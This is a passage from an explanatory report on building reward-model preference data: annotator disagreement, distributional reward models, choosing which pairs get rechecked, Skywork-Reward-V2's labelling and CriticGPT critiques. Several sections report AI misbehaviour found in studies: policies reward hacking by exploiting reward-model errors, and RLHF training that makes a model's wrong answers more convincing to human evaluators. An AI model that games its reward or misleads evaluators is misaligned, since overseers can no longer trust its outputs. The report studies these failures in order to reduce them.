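|---|---|---|
| Majority label from five annotators | 0.77 | 99.95% |
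| Soft label of 0.6 | 0.405 | 98% |
| Tie | 0 | 50% |

Even with a soft label, the policy almost always produces the kind of response that most annotators preferred. To get a different result, the developer has to identify the pairs on which annotators disagreed and treat them differently during policy training.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, so it can separate answers everyone finds mediocre from answers that some people love and others hate. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that predicts an average and a spread. To compare two answers, it calculates how the difference between their scores would vary across annotators. A difference within half a point means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant preference.

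Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will call a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one answer. An ordinary reward model would score the two answers equally in both cases.

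This model chose the preferred answer about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model, at 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Its AUROC for spotting strongly divided pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts the share of annotators who will give each score from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. Both clearly improve on models that did worse than guessing, but a filter based on either one would miss many divided pairs and flag many that people agree on.

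Predicting the share of annotators who give each score may work better because annotators often split into groups. If half give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5, a bell curve centred on 3 puts most of its weight on scores nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that disagreements in the same HelpSteer2 data are often clustered or polarised in this way. The paper's model can predict several peaks, and does so more often when annotators disagree more strongly.

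The spread of people's scores for an answer is hard to learn from comparisons alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a 3–2 split reflects a small difference between answers that people judge alike or a large difference between answers that divide them. They add rough labels that rate each answer as good, normal or bad, which fixes the scale.

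### Which choice works best

No method of handling split votes works best in every experiment. Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on several datasets with split votes. With MultiPref as the training data, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench than soft labels (75.9% against 71.7%), but with HelpSteer3, soft labels did better (79.4% against 77.7%). On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, soft labels did slightly better with both datasets and gave better-calibrated probabilities.

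The difference was larger once the researchers trained policies. The policy trained on majority-label rewards improved at first and then quickly got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in its reward model. The policy trained on soft-label rewards did better. Their own method did best, but it also used the good, normal or bad labels, which came from a stronger reward model or from AI judges. The ordinary models didn't have these labels, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from representing disagreement.

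Soft labels can also make models less certain about clear cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced MultiPref's majority labels with all the individual ones, the average probability that their Bradley-Terry model gave to its chosen answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed. The model was still no better at identifying pairs where they disagreed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similar trade-off in classifiers that detect sexism in Arabic comments. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

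The largest reported advantage for keeping disagreement comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected ratings of 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts from people in the United States and Germany, with about three raters per answer. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on the results. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

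| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, but it also supplied about three times as many training examples, since majority voting leaves one label per answer. The unanimous set was very small because raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Averaging is fairer to compare with majority voting because it also gives each answer one rating, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average also reflects how strongly people objected. If three raters score an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3. The result therefore supports using the strength of people's views more than it supports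 the claim that a model must learn from each dissenting vote separately.

None of these experiments shows that a policy handles ambiguous requests better. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity with an AI grader, and Fang and colleagues scored their policies with another reward model, which applies a single standard of quality. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy. A direct test would give the finished policies requests that people disagree about, then ask people on each side whether they find the answers acceptable.

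### When several answers are acceptable

Some disagreements may exist only because annotators had to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept as many as they liked.

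On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had the approval of two or more participants. The researchers argue that picking a single winner discards answers that a majority supports. They open with the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer depending on what the user means by Malaysia, and a good answer could give both.

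Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts, so the 79% doesn't show that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable. Their written reasons are better evidence. In one case, participants accepted an answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career obligations, even though a more pragmatic answer had won unanimous approval.

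Two acceptable answers can differ in quality, and a reward model can still give both high scores. The loss that Chua and colleagues describe happens when developers train only on the winner, or when a weak drift penalty lets a small gap in scores become a near-certain choice. The team did not train a reward model, so the study shows how asking about acceptability can reveal options that a forced choice hides, but not how this affects a policy.

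### Minority judgements and consistent rules

Critics of majority labels say the minority is sometimes right, or has more at stake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that few annotators belong to. For example, four annotators may read a statement as a harmless joke because they don't recognise a slur that the fifth does.

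Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem of unequal stakes with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that leaving out the grants is worth 1 point to each of the 80% who are well off, and including them is worth 10 points to each of the other 20%. Including them is better by 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of the labels go to the answer that leaves them out, which gives that answer a reward 1.39 higher. A soft label doesn't help, because it records how many people prefer each answer and not how strongly they prefer it.

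The case for a single rule is strongest when an answer could harm people other than the user. Suppose 60% of annotators would comply with a dangerous request and 40% would refuse, and the policy copies that split. A user who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting the answer at least once, so the refusals give almost no protection. Users with identical requests would also get different treatment for no reason anyone could explain.

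A consistent rule doesn't have to be the majority's. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should, which gives the most cautious person a veto. That might suit requests about weapons, but it would be a poor rule for the video game, where one nervous annotator could block a harmless answer for everyone. Length and technical level have little need for a common rule, since a chatbot can give a beginner and an expert different explanations without harming either. The need for a common rule therefore depends largely on who bears the consequences. Most of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were about matters like style, where such a rule is hardest to justify.

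When a company does need one rule, its reviewers can keep the annotators' original votes and reasons alongside the ruling. If the company later changes its policy on fictional violence, it can find the affected pairs and relabel them without guessing which old labels were unanimous.

An automated judge can mark a model down for following a sensible rule. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge scored compliance higher every time. On six unclear requests, a model asked for clarification, and it lost on five of them. A developer who chose models by these scores would tend to favour ones that comply and guess, whatever its reviewers had decided.

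## Choosing which comparisons people check again

Reviewers have time to recheck only a small part of a preference dataset, so somebody has to decide which pairs they see. The simplest method is random sampling, which gives a fair estimate of how often labels are wrong. If reviewers find mistakes in 13% of 1,000 random pairs, the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 11% and 15%.

Random checks are much worse at finding rare problems. Suppose one pair in 10,000 rewards an answer that gives a dangerous dose to patients with kidney disease. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 pairs contains at least one of these is

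1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one pair with the fault, a reviewer needs about 30,000 checks if they always recognise it, or about 43,000 if they recognise it only 70% of the time. A single pair can be mistaken for an ordinary slip, and a perfect reviewer would need about 63,000 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three.

A signal that flags likely faults can greatly reduce this work. A million pairs would contain about 100 of the dangerous ones. If a signal flags 10,000 pairs that include 50 of them, reviewers need to check only about 600 of the flagged pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. The other 50 are among the 990,000 pairs that nobody checks, so the project team needs to know what the signal tends to miss.

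### Disagreement between annotators

The most direct sign that a comparison should be checked again is disagreement between annotators. A project collects two or three labels per pair and sends the conflicting ones to a reviewer. But many projects collect few repeated labels. For the multilingual model described in *Aya Model* (2024), most examples were rated by only one annotator each, and the team repeated ratings only on selected tasks.

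Split votes reveal careless mistakes better than shared misconceptions. Three annotators who each slip 10% of the time will split on 27% of pairs. If 95% of annotators hold the same misconception, three of them will split on only 14% of the pairs it affects.

When AI models label the comparisons, reviewers have even fewer disagreements to check. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, while AI models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The AI models also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so much of the agreement between models may be justified. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and reviewers who look only at disagreements would miss them.

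### Small reward gaps and confident mistakes

When each pair has only one label, a project can score both answers in every pair with the reward model and send reviewers the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative to label. The Bradley-Terry formula supports this. If an answer has a probability p of winning, the information in one more label is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so a label on the evenly matched pair gives more than five times as much information.

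This calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly right, so the method is less likely to find a bias when annotators show it consistently. Suppose annotators chose a confident false answer over a hesitant correct one in 95% of many similar pairs. The reward model learns a gap of 2.9 in favour of the false answer, which puts these pairs far down the review list, below all those on which the model is undecided. Nobody corrects the labels, so the next reward model learns the same gap.

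Length bias can work this way: the confident mistakes of the WebGPT reward model mostly favoured longer answers.

One remedy is to use part of the budget to check random pairs on which the model is confident. Checking 200 of them gives an 87% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of such pairs, but only a 2% chance if it affects one in 10,000. Finding rarer errors requires people who deliberately search for failures. Once they find one, a developer can retrieve similar pairs, as Skywork did for its reward models.

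### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and re-check the answers on which their scores differ most. If the models learned different things from the same data, the spread of their scores can reveal that the data left a question open. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this spread can and cannot detect. Let S be the variance of the error that all the models share, U the variance of each model's own error, and J the number of models. Then, on average,

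disagreement = U × (J − 1) / J

error variance of the average score = S + U / J

The shared error S does not appear in the first formula. If five models have no shared error and U = 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of their average score is 0.2. If five other models have S = 1 and U = 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08, but the error variance is 1.02. A reviewer who used disagreement to choose which scores to check would check the first group's and skip the second's.

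Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If every model gives confident answers an extra point, the scores look exactly as they would if confidence really made answers one point better. Telling these cases apart requires an outside standard, such as trusted labels. Random mistakes in that standard look like an error shared by all the models, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two standards whose mistakes are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

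Experiments have found errors shared across models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the models differed from the start of pretraining, but some failures remained because every model made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgement of several models kept gaining reward while its accuracy on school mathematics fell.

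The evidence for using ensembles to choose pairs is also weak. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving found that choosing pairs this way worked no better than choosing at random, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error.

### Conflict between the label and the model

A reward model's scores can also contradict the labels it was trained on. For each pair, the project subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. A result of −2 means the model gave the labelled choice only a 12% chance of being preferred. The project reviews the pairs with the most negative results first. Training on four fifths of the data and scoring the remaining fifth is safer, because a model can memorise its training labels.

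Rechecking comparisons where the reward model's prediction differs from the label works well for isolated slips that contradict a pattern in the rest of the data. It can't find a bias that runs throughout the data, because the model learns the bias and its predictions match the labels. It also flags correct labels on rare cases. If annotators usually reward complete dosing instructions and a pharmacist rejects one set as unsafe for a kidney patient, the model's prediction will differ from the pharmacist's label. A reviewer without medical training might then reverse the correct label.

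### Influence functions

Influence functions use a small set of trusted labels as the outside standard. They estimate how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(pair)

Here g(pair) is the gradient, which is how the pair's loss changes with each model parameter, and g(trusted) is the same for the trusted set. H, the Hessian, describes how those gradients change across the training data. A positive influence means the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set.

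Suppose a reward model has one parameter, the number of points it awards for every extra 100 words, and it is currently zero. In a training pair, the winning answer is 100 words longer, so raising the parameter would reduce the loss, and the gradient is −0.5. In the trusted pair, the winning answer is 100 words shorter, so the gradient is +0.5. With H set to 1 for simplicity, the influence is −(0.5 × −0.5) = 0.25, so the training pair is suspect.

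Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made influence functions practical for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and calculating influence took another 92 seconds.

They tested it on simulated annotator bias. In 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In another 15,000, they flipped 4.17% to favour answers that AI models had rated as more sycophantic. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won and 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic answer had won.

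The researchers compared influence functions with two measures of a pair's distance from the trusted pairs in the model's internal representation, and with two measures of the reward model's uncertainty that closely resemble the small-gap and label-conflict signals. They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful. Influence functions reached an AUROC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, while the distance and uncertainty measures reached about 0.6. Influence functions also detected more of the flipped labels than either AI model at the same false-alarm rate, though the lead over GPT-4o on length was only 5.3%.

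Part of this advantage comes from the trusted set, which indicates what to look for. Flagging every pair in which the longer answer won would catch all the length flips, but also roughly 60–70% of the other pairs. The AUROC of this rule would be about 0.65 to 0.70, already better than the uncertainty measures.

The trusted set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. Fifty pairs were enough to detect the biases, though the AUROC fell to 0.62 when Min and colleagues took trusted pairs from HelpSteer2 instead. Somebody also has to suspect a bias before building a set that exposes it. A trusted set with no questions about kidney patients would probably do little to reveal bad labels on those questions.

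The team also applied the length test to HH-RLHF's original labels, and people re-checked the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones.

| Pairs checked | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Reviewers who followed the signal would find mistakes more than three times as often. But automatically flipping all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and introduced errors in 38, so a person still has to look at each one.

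A second experiment tested whether influence functions could guide non-experts towards expert labels. The annotators were a simulated expert, "Alice", and a simulated non-expert, "Bob". Both used the same human scores from HelpSteer2 but weighted them differently. Alice gave correctness a weight of 1.04 and verbosity −0.33. One version of Bob gave correctness 1.1 and verbosity 3, so he often chose a wordy answer over a more correct one. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob 8,218.

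Influence functions identified which of Bob's labels most helped or harmed predictions of Alice's choices, and an algorithm adjusted his weights accordingly. Bob's labels had matched Alice's on about 73% of pairs. The adjustment raised this agreement by 15.8%, but it raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Real annotators can't reset their priorities so precisely. Because Bob and Alice shared the same correctness scores, the experiment also doesn't cover non-experts who fail to notice wrong answers.

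### Routing pairs to people or AI labellers

The same signals can determine which pairs need a human label at all. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the model agreed with GPT-4o. They kept the labels with the strongest agreement, flipped those with the strongest disagreement, and used human labels for the pairs ranked just above the flipped ones. They left out many pairs in the middle of the ranking, counted each human label several times, and repeated the process with a new reward model.

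With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The models Sharma and colleagues examined predicted only about 71% of the choices in HH-RLHF, far below 89.6%, so the test pairs here may have been cleaner or easier than usual.

The researchers also trained policies on the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's.

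| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selection alone does not explain the improvement. When Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones, five rounds of corrections raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. A few corrections have little effect if thousands of similar wrong labels stay in the data.

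The method is weakest where GPT-4o and the reward model agree. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to do so too, and the affected pairs look the most trustworthy. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs in this region. Flipping labels without a human check can also make correct labels wrong in rare cases that contradict the usual pattern.

A project can also choose who labels each comparison. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should improve the reward model most. For the kidney patient, one pharmacist's label may be more useful than five from people who would have to guess.

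### Whether active selection beats random choice

Active selection uses what a model has learned so far to choose the next pairs for labelling. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, organised answers into a Swiss tournament, which matches contestants with similar records, and chose the pairings expected to be most informative. This worked better than random pairing when the labelling budget was small.

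Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random choice when they trained policies directly on newly generated answers. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest implied reward gaps. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random choice. Active selection prevented some collapses in the general ability of one model, Google's Gemma 2B, but it didn't raise win rates. The study tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with AI models as labellers.

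These experiments involve choosing unlabeled pairs to label. A method that wastes effort on that task could still be good at finding errors in existing labels, as the survey by Min and colleagues suggests.

### Why easy pairs can train better models

Several results favour choosing pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers with 30 language models and compared ways of choosing two answers per prompt for an AI judge to label. The table shows the improvement over the same base model, on scales from 0 to 1.

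| Method of choosing pairs | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a worse policy than random choice. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference was just under the 0.02 that the researchers count as significant. The last row shows that a large quality gap isn't enough by itself. A reward model that saw answers from only two models learned little about judging answers from other models, although the policy did well.

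*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why close pairs can be poor training data. If 55% of people prefer answer A, a single label treats one answer as the outright winner, and 45% of the time that answer is B. A single label reflects people's preferences much more accurately when 95% prefer A.

Researchers trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and trained again on those. Using the best 60% of the data raised a Llama 2 policy's win rate from 80% to 90%, as judged by GPT-4. Results generally worsened when they kept less than half the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference. They chose the best share for each model after seeing the test results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated.

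The filtered reward models also gave more confident scores without being better at picking the preferred answer in test pairs. With the same drift penalty, larger reward gaps push the policy harder, which may account for some of the improvement.

### When to re-check a hard pair and when to drop it

Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It matched the original labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% on the fifth with the largest. The small-gap labels could be mistakes that a reviewer should correct, or the answers could be so close that the choice between them is nearly random.

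A small pilot can tell these apart. Suppose two qualified people independently judge each of 100 small-gap pairs about medicine and 100 about poetry. If the doctors agree on 90% of theirs, there is usually a right answer to find, and paying for expert labels on the remaining medical pairs makes sense. If the poetry readers agree on only 55%, another label would add little, so the project can drop those pairs or keep the split as a soft label. If both answers to a medical question give the wrong dose, the project needs a better answer to compare, because the reward model can't learn the right dose from any label on that pair.

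Dropping every pair with a small gap would be a mistake, because a reward model may produce small gaps for cases that are rare in its training data. If 40 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 concern kidney patients, a filter that removes 40% of the data could remove all 40 and hardly change the average test score. Sorting pairs by topic before filtering, and keeping a minimum number from each topic, would prevent this.

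Test sets need the same care. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, includes only items on which three annotators agreed. It excludes, for example, cases where some annotators found an unusual format helpful in a formal message and others found it inappropriate. This makes errors on the remaining items easier to interpret, but a model could handle the excluded cases badly and still get a perfect score.

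## Giving reviewers help from other models

Even when a project sends the right pair for re-checking, the reviewer may lack the time or knowledge to judge it. A language model can help by searching for sources, running code or pointing out a possible error in seconds. But reviewers may also adopt the model's mistakes. If all reviewers use the same model, those mistakes push their labels in the same direction and create label bias.

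### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI used a small team of annotators and many language models to clean up 40 million existing preference pairs. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contained text written by AI models. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

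The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models wrote a description of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. For some pairs, annotators then corrected the description and decided which answer was better, producing the gold labels. Language models labelled many more pairs, using gold examples as a guide, to produce the silver labels. The researchers trained the reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.

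Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult leading chatbots but were not allowed to leave the decision to one. An annotator comparing two drug doses for a kidney patient would therefore have to look up the right dose rather than trust the more confidently worded answer.

Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Ten seconds is too short for a search, so some labels must have had much less checking than others. Fewer than 20 people together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the number of pairs in the final training set.

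The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators could not decide on. This probably made the gold labels more reliable, but it also removed many ambiguous cases.

### Finding pairs that resemble the model's mistakes

After each round, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model had judged badly. Let p be the probability the model gives to the answer that the annotator preferred. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is

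k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the model prefers the wrong answer, the search retrieves 8 similar pairs. If it prefers the right answer with a probability of 0.7, the search retrieves 3 (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up). At 0.9, it retrieves 1.

Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 gold pairs wrong and the other 800 right, each with a probability of 0.9. The search retrieves 1,600 pairs that resemble its mistakes and 800 that resemble its successes. Two thirds of the new pairs come from areas where the model fails, although it fails on only a fifth of the gold pairs.

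Because this rule uses human labels as the standard, it also catches confident mistakes, which a search for small reward gaps would miss. But like any trusted set, the gold pairs reveal mistakes only on the subjects they cover. The search compares the conversations and their descriptions, so it finds similar questions more easily than answers with similar faults.

Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. For each pair, the researchers included up to eight similar gold examples in the prompt, randomised the order of the two answers, and combined repeated judgements from several models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias.

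### Filtering millions of pairs automatically

In the second stage, models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any new human labels. One of two filters kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed even slightly with its existing label, and sent the other pairs to the language models for a new label.

The second filter used another reward model, trained only on gold labels. It kept a pair if both this gold model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with the existing label. About 5 million pairs passed this filter and needed no further labelling.

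The first filter cannot catch a bias that the public labels and the best reward model share. The gold model can catch it only if the annotators who made its labels were less biased.

To test the filters, people judged random samples of the results. They agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as filters, they agreed with only 71% and 60%. The gold labels therefore seem to have made the automatic filtering much better, but people still disagreed with about one in seven of the kept labels.

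### What the human work added

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of selecting new training pairs in the first round, measuring the reward model's average score across benchmarks. Selection by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human selection added 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points over their unguided labels.

A separate test varied the help that annotators received. The starting model scored 71.0.

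| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the generated description and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from bare human labels may not be real. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much harder to explain by differences between the sets. On this evidence, what annotators could look up mattered more than having a person choose the label.

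Both tests covered a single round. In the first test the amount of data also changed, because filtering removes pairs, so better labels may not account for the whole gain. The researchers later ran eight rounds in which models did the filtering without human guidance:

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
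| Filtered by models alone, with some rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with some rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

Filtering by models alone improved results by 2 points over eight rounds, but human guidance added nearly 5 more. When the researchers also reversed rejected labels, the difference grew to 8.5 points. This comparison could understate the human contribution, because the model-only version filtered the same pairs that the human-guided search had found.

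The result applies to the labelling models the team used. The newest reasoning models were too expensive at the time for large-scale labelling, and the team leaves open whether better models could make human labels unnecessary.

The developers ran all of these tests, and some developers also worked as annotators. They removed training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark prompts, which reduces one source of inflated scores. But an outside team would need to repeat the comparisons with its own annotators to show that the protocol works as well elsewhere.

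### Scores on misleading style and ties

The Hard part of RM-Bench comes close to testing for edge-case failures. It measures whether a reward model prefers a correct answer when the wrong one has a more attractive style. An earlier Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3%, about the same as guessing, and the new model with the same base scored 86.5%.

The new data does not fully explain the final score, since a reward model trained on the same 26 million pairs but based on Qwen3 8B scored only 70.1%. The size of the improvement also depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. The one that scored 49.3% was version 0.2, which averaged 64.7% across all of RM-Bench, while the original version averaged 71.8%. The improvement over the original version was therefore probably smaller on the Hard part too.

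The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is closer to ambiguous cases. It tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to several correct answers while keeping them above the wrong ones. The original Skywork 8B model scored 74.1 and the new one scored 81.2. The best competing model, which has 70 billion parameters and checks answers against written criteria, scored 90.6. The Qwen3 version scored 72.9, slightly below the original Llama model.

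The training data may explain part of this smaller gain. The team discarded pairs that annotators could not decide, and every label marked one answer as better, so the labels could not teach the model that two answers are equally good. But even a high score on Ties would be weak evidence of how a model handles questions on which people disagree because their values differ, since the benchmark has a known set of correct answers.

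The improvement carried over to policies. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy against different reward models and tested it on four chat benchmarks scored by AI judges. Its average score before reinforcement learning was 33.2. Training against the older 8B reward model lowered it to 31.6, while training against the new one instead raised it to 40.9. These are averages over general requests, so they don't show how the policy handles rare cases.

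### Critiques that point out faults

A model can list the faults in an answer instead of proposing a label, and leave the reviewer to decide how much each fault matters. This should help most with errors that people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

In an early large test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that ranked highly.

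CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to people's shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

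The model also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working unaided. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so a bug the model missed could easily go unnoticed.

False alarms matter most when serious faults are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a serious fault, and a critic finds 80 of them but also raises a false alarm on a fifth of the 900 sound answers. A reviewer who accepts every critique would mark down 80 faulty answers and 180 sound ones. A reviewer who checks each critique and judges it correctly nine times in ten would mark down 72 faulty answers and 18 sound ones.

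McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second annotator gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly low rating.

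The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so part of the difference should come from those answers being worse to begin with. The critiques may also have helped people notice real faults, or led them to penalise harmless ones. Having a separate group judge the same answers without critiques would show how much of the difference comes from reading the critiques. Experts could then check whether the additional faults were real.

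The researchers acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. They did not train a policy on labels made with the critic's help, so the study shows better bug detection but does not test whether a model trained on those labels would behave better.

### Annotators who follow the suggestion

More recent trials show how people respond when the help is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves and planted errors in some. They scored each person on seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones.

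People judged about two thirds of the suggestions correctly. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%. Their success depended on what they had to know to see the error:

| Planted error | Share of cases in which people caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

On another table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting rule. Only 21% of people accepted it, even though the rules were on every screen. By checking suggestions against a table, people therefore caught most copying errors, but they caught few errors that required them to understand and apply a guideline.

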